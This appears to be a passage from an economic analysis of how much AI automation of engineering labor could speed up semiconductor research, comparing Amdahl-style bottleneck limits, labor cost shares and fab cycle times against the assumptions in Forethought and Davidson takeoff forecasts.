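Jones gets 2.25 again in an example that does automate labor. Machines do half the tasks at first and then take over the rest, but they are no better at the new tasks than at the old ones. AI that is far better than people would give a larger gain.

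Jones also considers machines that become infinitely productive and take over human tasks at the same time. Progress speeds up by a factor of 4 if they take over a quarter of the human tasks, and by a factor of 225 if they take over 90%. But these figures assume that *all* machines improve without limit, which in a chip laboratory would mean free wafers and instant etching. Jones notes that such speedups would be even harder to reach if experimental machines didn't improve.

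The same algebra gives the speed-up if AI does its share of the human tasks instantly while the non-labor third of the budget buys the same things at the same prices as before. Taking over a quarter of the human tasks then gives a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 4, and taking over 90% gives 6.3 instead of 225. Even if AI takes over every human task, the speed-up is at most 9. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, so with these numbers automating only labor would fall just short of that.

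All of these are initial gains, and how long they last depends on the returns parameter, which measures how quickly further progress gets harder.

### Fixed wafers or a fixed budget

A version of the model with only two inputs shows why a cost share alone doesn't determine the ceiling. Let *n* be the non-labor share of the budget, *x* the amount of non-labor inputs compared with today, and *k* the amount of labor compared with today. Research output compared with today is:

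output = (*n* × *x*^θ + *L* × *k*^θ)^(1/θ)

The weights are today's cost shares, which is correct if companies already divide their budgets well. Setting theta to −1 and keeping the non-labor inputs fixed (*x* = 1) turns the formula into Amdahl's law, so Amdahl's law already contains an assumption about bottlenecks. Jones also makes this connection and describes the speed of a computer system as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

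If labor becomes unlimited and θ is negative, the labor term disappears and output becomes *x* × *n*^(1/θ). With *n* = 0.343 and θ = −1, output is 2.9 times today's level if the company has the same wafers and tools as before. If it spends the saved wages on more of them, it can buy 2.9 times as many, and output rises to 8.5 times today's level.

The table gives the results for other values of theta. These are calculations, not measurements, and they treat all non-labor spending as physical inputs, although some of it pays for software and services. In the fixed-budget columns, engineering work costs either a tenth as much or nothing, and the company reallocates its budget to get the most research.

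| Theta | Fixed wafers and tools, labor × 10 | Fixed wafers and tools, no limit on labor | Fixed budget, labor at a tenth of the cost | Fixed budget, free labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (strict fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| −0.43 | 3.5 | 12 | 3.8 | 35 |
| −0.25 | 3.9 | 72 | 4.0 | 211 |
| 0 | 4.5 | No ceiling | 4.5 | No ceiling |

Under fixed proportions, each experiment needs a set amount of engineering and a set number of wafers. Extra engineers are useless without extra wafers, so research goes no faster (a speed-up of 1). If the company can spend its saved wages on wafers, it can run 2.9 times as many experiments.

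The number 2.9 appears twice in the table with different meanings. In one case, a laboratory with the same equipment makes faster progress because its engineers use the equipment better. In the other, the laboratory has 2.9 times as much equipment, but its engineers use it no better than before.

The ceilings vary widely, but making labor ten times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 2.4 to 4.5 in every case except the one where extra engineers are useless. For small improvements, theta hardly matters. Raising labor productivity by 10% speeds up research by about 6%, whether theta is −1 or 0. Jones shows that the effect of a small improvement in machines depends only on their share of spending, and the same is true of labor.

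Theta therefore matters a lot for forecasting the effect of unlimited AI labor, but much less for forecasting the effect of AI that makes engineers twice as productive. If engineers become twice as productive and equipment stays fixed, research goes about 1.5 times as fast with theta at −1 and about 1.6 times as fast with theta at 0.

Whether to assume fixed equipment or a fixed budget depends mostly on the time period. Over a few months, a laboratory must use the tools it already has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can put improved AI software back into research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

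Over a longer period, a company could buy more equipment with the money it saves on wages. But the fixed-budget figures assume that buying more equipment doesn't raise its price. Jones takes prices as given, partly because research is only about 3% of the economy. That assumption makes less sense for chip research, which depends on a few suppliers of specialized machines. ASML sold only three high-NA lithography machines in the first half of 2026. If every chip company tried to buy nearly three times as many research tools at once, prices would rise and many orders would be delayed. The 8.5 figure is therefore too high for the first few years, even if theta is −1.

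The chips and electricity that run AI labor cost money, but a company would record that cost under computing or services instead of labor. As AI replaces engineers, the labor share in company accounts could fall sharply even if the laboratory uses its wafers as before.

Cheaper labor also changes the spending shares. With a fixed budget and theta at −1, cutting the cost of engineering work by 90% would reduce its share of spending from 66% to 38%, counting the cost of AI as labor. Using 38% in Amdahl's formula would give the remaining possible speedup, not the total speedup since people did the work. Calculating the total requires the labor share from a year before AI did much of the work, which favors using the 2021 survey.

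### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's case for a theta near −1 rests mainly on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analyzed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found a theta below zero in every one, with a median of about −1.

But Ahmadpoor and Jones varied the people in the research, not the machines, so their result is evidence about how far one researcher can make up for another. A better engineer may not make up for having fewer wafers to the same extent.

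Jones also uses historical examples. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, solved an important problem in biology but didn't greatly speed up drug development as a whole.

These examples are good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but we can't use them to tell whether theta is −1 or −0.25. Suppose calculation once made up a tenth of the cost of economic research. Making it free would have made progress 1.2 times as fast if theta is −1 and 1.7 times as fast if it is −0.25, but nobody measures progress in economics well enough to notice the difference.

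Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) give the most direct estimate for people and equipment in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They compared US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 with the amount of research labor and research capital, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.7–0.8. That is equivalent to a theta between −0.43 and −0.25, which implies bottlenecks, but weaker ones than Jones assumes.

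Taken at face value, this estimate would raise the ceiling with fixed equipment from 2.9 to somewhere between 12 and 72. There are several reasons not to rely on that:

- It covers the whole US economy, and chip research may depend on equipment more than most research does.
- Patent applications are a poor measure of progress in chips. A company can file many patents on a process that never reaches production.
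- "Research capital" is the accumulated value of past research investment, with 15% written off each year. It isn't a count of laboratory machines.
- The estimate depends on how the model treats changes in productivity. One version gave an elasticity of 2.5, though it fitted the data much less well than the two that Growiec and colleagues prefer.

The estimated elasticity may also not hold if labor were automated, because that would be far outside the range of the data. Over the study period, research capital grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than research labor, so capital per researcher roughly doubled. Automating labor would push that ratio much further in the opposite direction, for example to a thousand AI engineers sharing one etching machine.

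*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (Ekerdt, 2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, supports the view that people and capital are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. It also attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to growth in inputs other than labor. If that is right, past progress depended more on giving researchers better resources than on hiring more of them. But AI could improve some of those resources, such as computers and software.

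AI companies face a similar trade-off between researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution) at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean no ceiling on the speedup from automating labor alone. When they measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean the two are needed in fixed proportions.

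The results differ because computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, while a single experiment at the largest scale became more expensive. Chip experiments have also become more expensive with each node, partly because masks cost more. If the newest node is what matters, the cost of a largest-scale experiment seems the better comparison, and chip research would be closer to fixed proportions than Growiec and colleagues' estimate suggests.

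Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. That estimate is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that theta is minus infinity.

Strict fixed proportions also don't fit what engineers do. In Lam's simulated etching task, senior engineers' skill cut spending on experiments to about half of what newcomers spent. A theta of 0 isn't plausible either, because even unlimited skill probably couldn't replace experiments altogether. Engineers still have to test whether the process works on real silicon.

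A theta of −1 is a sensible cautious assumption, and −0.25 is an optimistic one. Across that range, making labor ten times as productive would speed up research 2.4 to 3.9 times with fixed equipment, and 3.3 to 4.0 times with a fixed budget. The corresponding ceilings on the speedup run from 2.9 to 211 times, too wide a range to be much use in a forecast.

### Work that stays with technicians

The 66% labor share includes technicians who load wafers, repair pumps and replace worn parts. AI software might tell them sooner what to do, but it couldn't do this work without a capable robot.

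If technicians and support staff are excluded, the share of spending on work that AI could automate is about 56–60%. The maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law then falls from 2.9 to 2.3–2.5, and the speed-up from making researchers ten times as fast falls from 2.4 to 2.0–2.2.

The correction is much larger for companies that make chip machinery. Their overall labor share of 58% gives a maximum speedup of 2.4 times, but counting only the 33–42% that goes to researchers lowers it to between 1.5 and 1.7 times.

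Some of the work researchers do is also physical, such as setting up a machine or preparing a sample for the microscope. If that takes up a tenth of their time, the share that AI could automate falls from 56% to about 50%, and the limit on the speedup is 2.0. But some of the support staff's work is clerical and should be easy to automate, so excluding all their work is a little too strict.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for AI's speed and the range of tasks it can do, and assumes that AI never becomes able to do every task. In Amdahl's formula, doing 90% of the labor instantly and leaving the rest to people has the same effect as making all of it ten times as fast. At the 2021 labor share, either would speed up research by a factor of 2.4. Once AI does its 90% instantly, making it faster would add nothing, but enabling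 it to do another 5% of the labor would raise the speed-up to 2.7.

Nobody has measured how much of the work in chip research AI can't do. Chan and colleagues say that even for AI research, there is no data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress. Process engineering is probably harder to automate completely than AI research, because more of the work happens beside physical equipment.

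A company could also use the wages it saves on researchers to hire more technicians. This would help if there are too few people to run the machines, but not if the machines are already in use all day. If robots become good enough to do technicians' work, the share that AI could automate goes back up to 66%.

### Engineering in tools and licenses

Part of a chip company's non-labor spending pays for engineers at its suppliers, who design its tools and write its software. If AI makes their work cheaper too, the company's non-labor costs could fall.

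If suppliers' engineering makes up a fifth of non-labor spending and AI can automate it too, the part of the research budget that AI can't make cheaper falls from 34.3% to 27.4%, and Amdahl's limit on the speed-up rises from 2.9 to 3.6 times. If AI made engineers at both the chip company and its suppliers only ten times as productive, research would go 2.9 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times if only the chip company's engineers became more productive.

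Nobody publishes the share of non-labor spending that pays for suppliers' engineers, but a fifth is plausible. SemiAnalysis estimates that design software and designs licensed from its vendors make up 12–15% of the chip industry's research spending. If half of that money pays for engineers, they account for 6–7.5% of research budgets, or 17–22% of the non-labor share in the 2021 survey. The engineering that goes into machines and materials would add to that. Software is a smaller part of the budget in process development, so to reach a fifth there, more of the suppliers' labor would have to be in the tools.

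The correction works only if suppliers lower their prices. Chip companies can choose between several suppliers for some inputs, but only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has raised their price with each generation. A supplier without competitors could keep most of its savings from AI as profit. Chip companies might still benefit if the supplier used AI to develop better machines, but they would have to wait for it to build and test them.

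Lower prices also take time to reach a research budget, because companies are still depreciating the tools they bought earlier. And a cheaper tool doesn't process a wafer any faster, so for a laboratory that can't get more machine time, the 3.6 figure overstates how much sooner a project would finish. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how much more research a company could eventually buy with the same money.

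The two corrections largely cancel out. If the work of technicians and support staff stays manual, and a fifth of non-labor spending pays for suppliers' engineering, AI could automate or cheapen about 63% of the budget. The Amdahl limit is then 2.7, slightly below the 2.9 from the survey's labor share alone.

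## How forecasts of AI progress use the labor share

Better chips let AI companies run more AI, which could then do more chip research. To estimate whether this loop would keep accelerating progress, forecasters multiply the labor share of chip research spending by the returns parameter. At current estimates of that parameter, progress would accelerate even if the labor share were only 30%.

### The returns parameter

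The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times a technology doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. The total includes all earlier work, because today's chips build on it. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough note for the research organization Forethought, counts a year's work by 200 people as twice as much research as a year's work by 100.

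If AI does the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Suppose AI's yearly research output is proportional to how good the technology is. Suppose also that past research totals 100 units and AI now adds 10 units a year, so the first doubling of total research takes 10 years. The second doubling requires another 200 units, and the third another 400. The table shows how long each doubling takes if, for simplicity, AI's yearly output changes only at the end of each doubling.

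| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 months |

If *r* is 3, the technology becomes eight times as good during the first doubling, so AI then does 80 units of research a year. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but AI works eight times as fast.

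Davidson and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually as any technology approaches physical limits. Self-accelerating progress is therefore temporary, and the labor share affects both whether it starts and how long it lasts.

### Forethought's 60%

Forecasters usually measure chip technology by how many calculations a dollar buys. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) divides the growth of this number by the growth of cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research to get *r*.

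| Period | Growth in calculations per dollar, % a year | Growth in cumulative research, % a year | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 (both periods together) | 53 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 28 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Davidson uses the last figure, 5.2, as a median estimate of the current value. This figure covers everything that research money buys, including wafers and tools.

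The Forethought note starts from this estimate, rounded to 5. Davidson and colleagues then assume, without giving a source, that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers *r* to 3.

Next they double *r* to about 6, because better chips let a company train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it. They then cut it to about 4, because *r* should keep falling as the easiest improvements are used up. They make a further, unspecified cut because some experts think the current way of making chips is near its limits. They still expect *r* to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance that the chip-technology loop accelerates by itself at very roughly 65%.

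The 60% is a reasonable guess, since thinking work probably accounted for 56–60% of chip research spending in the 2021 US survey. But the note defines the loop as automating the thinking work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and labor of all kinds makes up only a little over half of those three companies' combined research spending. Using that share would lower *r* from 3 to about 2.6.

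The table shows how *r* depends on the share. The last column applies Forethought's doubling and its one-third cut (from 6 to 4).

| Share of research AI could do | Similar to | *r* before other adjustments | *r* after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.30 | imec (34%) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.41 | TSMC | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 | Forethought's assumption | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.66 | US survey, 2021 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

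Before other adjustments, *r* stays above 1 until the labor share falls to 20%. The doubling matters more than the exact share. Without the doubling but with the cut for harder problems, the share would have to exceed 30% to keep *r* above 1, and imec's would only just be high enough.

Replacing 60% with 66% should hardly change the 65% judgment, which rests on other doubts. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra computing might not make AI much more intelligent, and that extra intelligence might not help much if something else is holding up research. They also leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so they think the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

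### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's earlier report contains a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, that estimates how long the world would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median estimate was about three years, according to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

A simple version of the model gives the input to hardware research as:

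research input = *K*^0.3 × *L*^(0.7 × (1 − *f*)) × *C*^(0.7 × *f*)

*K* is physical capital, such as laboratory equipment. *L* is human labor, *C* is AI labor, and *f* is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. Once AI does all of them, *f* is 1 and the formula becomes *K*^0.3 × *C*^0.7.

Davidson bases the 30% for physical capital on data in which labor's share of research spending is 65%, or perhaps as much as 90% if some unclear categories count as labor. Davidson notes that these data cover research in general, not hardware specifically. In the model, all human research work counts as cognitive, but Davidson suggests counting manual work as a task for physical capital, which would lower the 70% for cognitive work.

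With capital fixed, the loop accelerates itself when *r* times the cognitive share is above 1. Davidson's numbers give 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, well above that threshold.

The share also affects how soon AI becomes important. Davidson expects research spending to grow by 17% a year once people recognize AI's economic potential, and AI labor to grow by about 100% a year. At those rates, AI adds more to the growth of hardware research than people and equipment do once it has taken over about a quarter of the cognitive tasks. That threshold would rise to about 41% of the tasks if the cognitive share were 41%, as at TSMC, and to 57% if the share were 30%.

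In the full version of the model, computers also do a constant fraction of the research tasks, and these tasks speed up as chips improve. This is a fair description of chip simulation, and it means that not all of the non-labor share slows the loop. Nvidia's non-labor research spending, for instance, seems to be mostly on computing.

In the full model, *r* also falls steadily as chips approach their physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that chip technology could still improve AI's effective computing power about a millionfold. If *r* for all inputs starts at 5 and falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at that limit, a cognitive share of 60% allows progress to accelerate until chips are 10,000 times better, while a share of 30% allows it only until they are 100 times better. The labor share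 therefore has a large effect on how far the loop could go, although these figures leave out Forethought's doubling.

### Counting wafers as researchers

The spending data behind these estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They measured the research behind it by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

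If a company spends $70 million on engineers at $350,000 each and $30 million on wafers, it employs 200 engineers. This method divides the full $100 million by $350,000 and counts 286 researchers, so its headcount includes spending on wafers and tools. A forecaster who wants *r* for labor alone still has to multiply by the labor share.

Davidson uses the same spending figures but adjusts them for general inflation instead of wages. This makes research input grow faster and *r* smaller. If researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices, as Davidson assumes for software researchers, adjusting for wages would lower the recent growth of research input from 5.4% to about 3.4% a year and raise the estimate of *r* from 5.2 to about 8.

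Since the money buys both people and equipment, a more accurate method than either would deflate the labor portion by wages and the rest by equipment prices. If the labor share is 66% and equipment prices rise at the general rate of inflation, *r* would be about 6.9. Multiplying by the labor share gives 4.5 for labor alone, compared with 3.4 under Davidson's method. The choice of deflator therefore affects the result more than whether the labor share is 60% or 66%.

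Counting only engineers would avoid the problem with wages, but it would make the estimate of *r* too high if companies gave each engineer more wafers and better tools over the years. All of the progress would be credited to the engineers, even though some of it came from the wafers and tools.

Using one *r* for all chip research also hides the difference between chip design and process development. Design has a labor share of perhaps 80%, and multiplying that by 5 would give an *r* of 4 for a loop that improves only designs. But past gains in calculations per dollar came from better manufacturing as well as better designs, so design alone may not have produced them.

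### An exponent or a ceiling

These forecasts use the labor share as an exponent on labor. If AI labor doubles and everything else stays the same, a share of 60% raises research input by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Each further doubling raises it by the same factor. A low share makes this factor smaller, which slows the feedback loop between AI progress and research but doesn't stop it.

Amdahl's law uses the same share to set a ceiling. The table compares the two methods, with equipment fixed in both.

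| AI labor compared with today's labor | Exponent, 60% share | Amdahl, 60% share | Exponent, 30% share | Amdahl, 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4,000 | 2.5 | 63 | 1.4 |

Using the labor share as an exponent and applying Amdahl's law give results that differ by less than a factor of two at ten times today's labor. At a million times, with a 60% share, the gap is a factor of about 1,600. Jones's bottleneck parameter (theta) is 0 for the exponent method and −1 for Amdahl's law.

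If there is a fixed limit on how much AI can speed up chip research, progress can't keep accelerating, however high *r* is. If AI made the research 2.5 times as fast but never faster, cumulative research would at first grow by 13.5% a year instead of 5.4%. With *r* at 5.2, calculations per dollar would double about once a year instead of every two and a half years. After seven years or so, cumulative research would have doubled, so the same yearly effort would increase it by only half the percentage it did at first. Calculations per dollar would then take two years to double.

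That would not be an explosion, but chips would still improve about 37-fold in those seven years, compared with 8-fold at the recent rate.

The full version of Davidson's simulation falls between the two methods. It combines capital, labor and computing with a function that allows for bottlenecks, much like Jones's (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). Davidson reports that unlimited cognitive labor would raise output across the whole economy only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same, which corresponds to a theta of −0.5 when capital's share is one half.

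Davidson chose weaker bottlenecks for research than for the whole economy. If hardware research had the same theta as the whole economy and a capital share of 30%, the ceiling on research with fixed equipment would be 11 times today's level, so the model's ceiling should be higher. The condition that *r* times the cognitive share must be above 1 comes from the simpler version of the model, which has no ceiling.

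### The case for weak bottlenecks

Davidson assumes weaker bottlenecks in research on the basis of a thought experiment. If someone copied the smartest minds onto computers and ran billions of them at 100 times normal speed, research would probably go much faster, even with the same laboratories. This is plausible for mathematics or software but less convincing for process development, which depends on machine time.

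Davidson also estimates that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed is worth ten times as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, because a thousand people working for a year often duplicate each other's efforts, while one person working for a thousand years would not. Davidson adds a factor of 3 because AI needs no sleep or leisure, and a factor of 2 for motivation. Together, these factors imply that an AI researcher is 60 times as productive as a human one.

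Critics doubt that research can absorb so many extra workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the usual argument infers an explosion from historical growth rates, and argues that limits on parallel research could delay it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that the model's dates depend heavily on its penalty for parallel work.

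Davidson answers that past researchers also duplicated work, so the historical data already include the penalty. If we assume a larger penalty, the underlying *r* must have been higher to produce the observed progress, and the two changes cancel out. This works if research effort grows steadily, as it did in the past. Davidson acknowledges that if effort suddenly grows faster, a larger penalty lengthens the delay before progress catches up.

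Even without this penalty, a sudden increase in the growth of yearly spending takes more than ten years to have its full effect in Davidson's calculation, because *r* applies to cumulative research. A large one-time jump in effort, which AI might provide, would shorten this delay.

The same LessWrong commenter expects that as companies expand technologies such as robotics, things that weren't scarce before will become scarce for a while. New chips also involve a delay, because AI can't benefit fully from a better design until factories have made enough chips that use it. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start making a new design within weeks, but would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. They base the one-year estimate on how quickly Nvidia's sales of AI chips have been doubling.

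### Newer versions of the model

The economist Basil Halperin, Davidson and two colleagues have since built a model that connects chip research with the rest of the economy. In slides from April 2025, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, give the condition for explosive growth as roughly:

0.5*f*ₐ + *f*ᵧ + *f*ₛ + 5*f*ₕ > 1

Each *f* is the fraction of labor that AI has automated in one area: general research (*f*ₐ), production of goods and services (*f*ᵧ), software research (*f*ₛ) or hardware research (*f*ₕ). The 5 is the value of *r* for hardware, taken from Bloom and colleagues.

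By this formula, automating 20% of the labor in hardware research would be enough by itself. But labor is the only research input in the slides' equation for hardware, which amounts to a labor share of 100%. If the share is 60% and equipment stays fixed, AI would have to automate 33% of that labor. It would have to automate about half at TSMC's share of 41%, and two-thirds at a share of 30%.

So the forecasts have used shares of 60%, 70% and, in effect, 100%. None of these numbers comes from chip companies' research budgets.

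The 2026 version of the work, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on automating several fields at once. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that heads toward infinity.

The formula from the 2025 slides shows how the labor share could affect such a result. The slides estimate *r* for software at 0.825 based on the chess program Stockfish, and at about 1.3 based on other programs. At 1.3, automating software research is enough to pass the threshold, whatever the labor share of chip research. At 0.825, the total is 1.15 with 5% automation elsewhere. A hardware labor share of 60% lowers that total to 1.05, and a share of 30% lowers it to 0.98, just below the threshold.

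In their 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In chip research, however, the tasks left after AI has automated the thinking are physical, and AI couldn't take them over without robots and faster machines.

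## Whether the physical share is fixed

A 2-nanometer wafer typically takes about 120 days to go through a factory, and faster engineers can do little to shorten that. The 2.9-fold limit on speeding up US chip research is calculated from shares of spending, so it doesn't reflect how long each part of the work takes. It is also based on researchers always needing as many wafers as they do now, even if AI helps them learn more from each one.

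For process development, calculating the limit from shares of time instead of money can lower it to about 1.5. The limit would rise if development needed fewer wafers, but most of the evidence that AI reduces the need for physical experiments comes from simulations.

### How long wafers and masks take

The 120-day figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to start mass-producing 2-nanometer chips in 2027, according to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). Rapidus has an interest in making its competitors look slow, but the figure fits the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 estimate of 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers.

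Fabs usually measure cycle time in days per mask layer. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days, and 0.8 days for the best fabs. A 28-nanometer chip had 40 to 50 layers, and the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometers. At 1.5 days each, 80 layers take 120 days. EUV lithography has since replaced some of the repeated patterning passes, so newer nodes may not have many more layers.

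Wafers spend most of that time waiting. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but a robot might not collect the batch for 45 minutes, because no wafer leaves until the whole batch is done. The batch then joins the queue for the next machine.

A fab can let urgent batches, called hot lots, skip the queues. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2007) set goals for normal and urgent batches of 25 wafers. The table applies these goals to an 80-layer process.

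| Type of batch | Days per layer, 2007 | Days for 80 layers | Days per layer, goal for 2022 | Days for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 120 | 1.05 | 84 |
| Hot lot | 0.55 | 44 | 0.39 | 31 |
| Super hot lot | 0.32 | 26 | 0.30 | 24 |

These figures are an industry group's goals, not measurements. If 2-nanometer wafers take 120 days, fabs have missed the 2022 goal for normal batches, unless the newest processes have well over 100 layers.

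In the same roadmap, a normal batch takes 3.1 times as long as the processing itself. About 80 of the 120 days would therefore be spent waiting, and a company can shorten the wait by buying more tools. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilization can run at raw processing times. Smaller batches are also faster, with the roadmap listing one day per layer for a batch of 12 wafers instead of 1.5.

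But not every batch can skip the queue. The roadmap assumes that only 5% of batches are hot lots and 1% are super hot lots. A research line can give more of its wafers priority if it leaves its tools idle part of the time, which raises depreciation per wafer. So a company can speed up the physical part of research only by spending a larger share of its research budget on it.

Rapidus has built its business around this trade. It processes wafers one at a time in every step of the first part of manufacturing, while other fabs process them in batches for some steps. It promises to finish a normal order in 50 days and a hot lot in 15. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had results from working transistors 12 days after its first batch started, though those wafers probably didn't go through every wiring layer.

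Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says that this method lowers the output of some tools, needs more expensive equipment and could even make production take longer. In 2026 the promised times were still targets, and testing was under way, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*.

Masks usually add less time than wafers. Mask makers took an average of 11 days to make and deliver a mask for processes from 7 to just under 11 nanometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019). EUV masks probably take longer. Of the industry experts surveyed in 2022, 70% expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer than the best masks for older lithography took at the time of the survey (Semiconductor Digest, 2022).

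Mask shops can work on several masks at once, and a fab can start processing wafers once it has the masks for the first few layers. New masks might therefore delay an experiment by about two weeks, even if the full set takes longer to make. If engineers change only a late layer, the mask shop can make the new mask while the fab processes the earlier layers.

### The limit for one learning cycle

Suppose 20 engineers want to test a change to a manufacturing process on a batch of 25 wafers, using masks they already have. They spend two weeks planning. The wafers then go through 80 layers, measurement and electrical testing take a week, and the engineers spend another two weeks studying the results.

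The table uses the pay, software and wafer costs from the earlier process-development budget. The length of each engineering stage is an assumption.

| | Normal batch | Hot lot | Super hot lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, days | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Wafer processing, days | 120 | 44 | 26 |
| Measurement and testing, days | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total, days** | **155** | **79** | **61** |
| Engineering's share of time | 18% | 35% | 46% |
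| Labor's share of cost | 73% | 63% | 59% |
| Amdahl limit from time | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Amdahl limit from cost | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

With a hot lot, wafer processing takes 56% of the time, but wafers are only 26% of the cost. If AI did all the engineering instantly, the cycle would still take 51 days, so research would go 1.5 times as fast. Making the engineers ten times as fast would achieve nearly all of that speedup.

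The cost-based limit is more misleading when wafers take longer to make. Staff are paid while they wait for wafers, so a longer wait raises labor's share of the cost while lowering the share of time spent on engineering.

In practice, engineers work on other experiments while they wait. If the team ran two hot lots at a time, labor would be 50% of the cost and the cost-based limit would fall to 2.0, much closer to the time-based limit. The labor shares of 41–45% estimated for process development are therefore a better guide to speed than the 66% in the US survey.

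The time-based limit applies when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If engineers only need to compare many settings for one step, AI could plan all the experiments at once and the fab could run them together, as long as it had enough wafers and tools.

The type of experiment matters as much as the priority of the wafers. A short-loop wafer that goes through ten layers as a hot lot spends about six days in the line. With the same 28 days of engineering and a week of testing, the limit is 3.2, slightly above the 2.9 from the US survey. If Rapidus can process a full wafer in 15 days, the limit for the full sequence is 2.3.

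Skipping the queues can speed up the cycle more than automating the engineering. Running wafers as a super hot lot instead of a normal batch makes the cycle 2.5 times as fast, while automating all the engineering and leaving the wafers in the queue makes it 1.2 times as fast. Doing both makes it 4.7 times as fast. If AI makes engineering cheap, chip companies would have a good reason to spend some of the savings on spare tools to shorten the queues.

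### The limit for chip design

For chip design, the time-based limit is higher than the cost-based one. The leading-edge chip in the earlier example had a 60% labor share, which gave a cost-based limit of 2.5. The project took two and a half years and two tape-outs. If the first chips arrive ten weeks after each tape-out, the two waits take up 15% of that time, and the time-based limit is 6.5.

Ten weeks may be too short for a 2-nanometer chip. If the first masks take 11 days and the wafers take 120, the waits take up 29% of the project and limit the speedup to 3.5 times. Testing the returned chips would lower that limit further, because some tests have to run for a set time.

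The limit is higher for chip design than for process development because a design company waits for silicon only a few times, while a process team waits in almost every cycle.

### Engineers against algorithms

All these limits assume that better engineers need just as many experiments. Kanarik and colleagues tested this assumption in their simulated task of etching a deep hole, in which players paid for each recipe they tried. Each recipe had 11 settings, and its result had to meet six requirements at once. A recipe chosen at random had about a 0.003% chance of success.

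The human players were three engineers with more than seven years' experience, three with less than one year and three people with no relevant experience. They saw measurements and a picture of the hole after each batch of recipes. The best engineer's cost of $105,000 became the benchmark.

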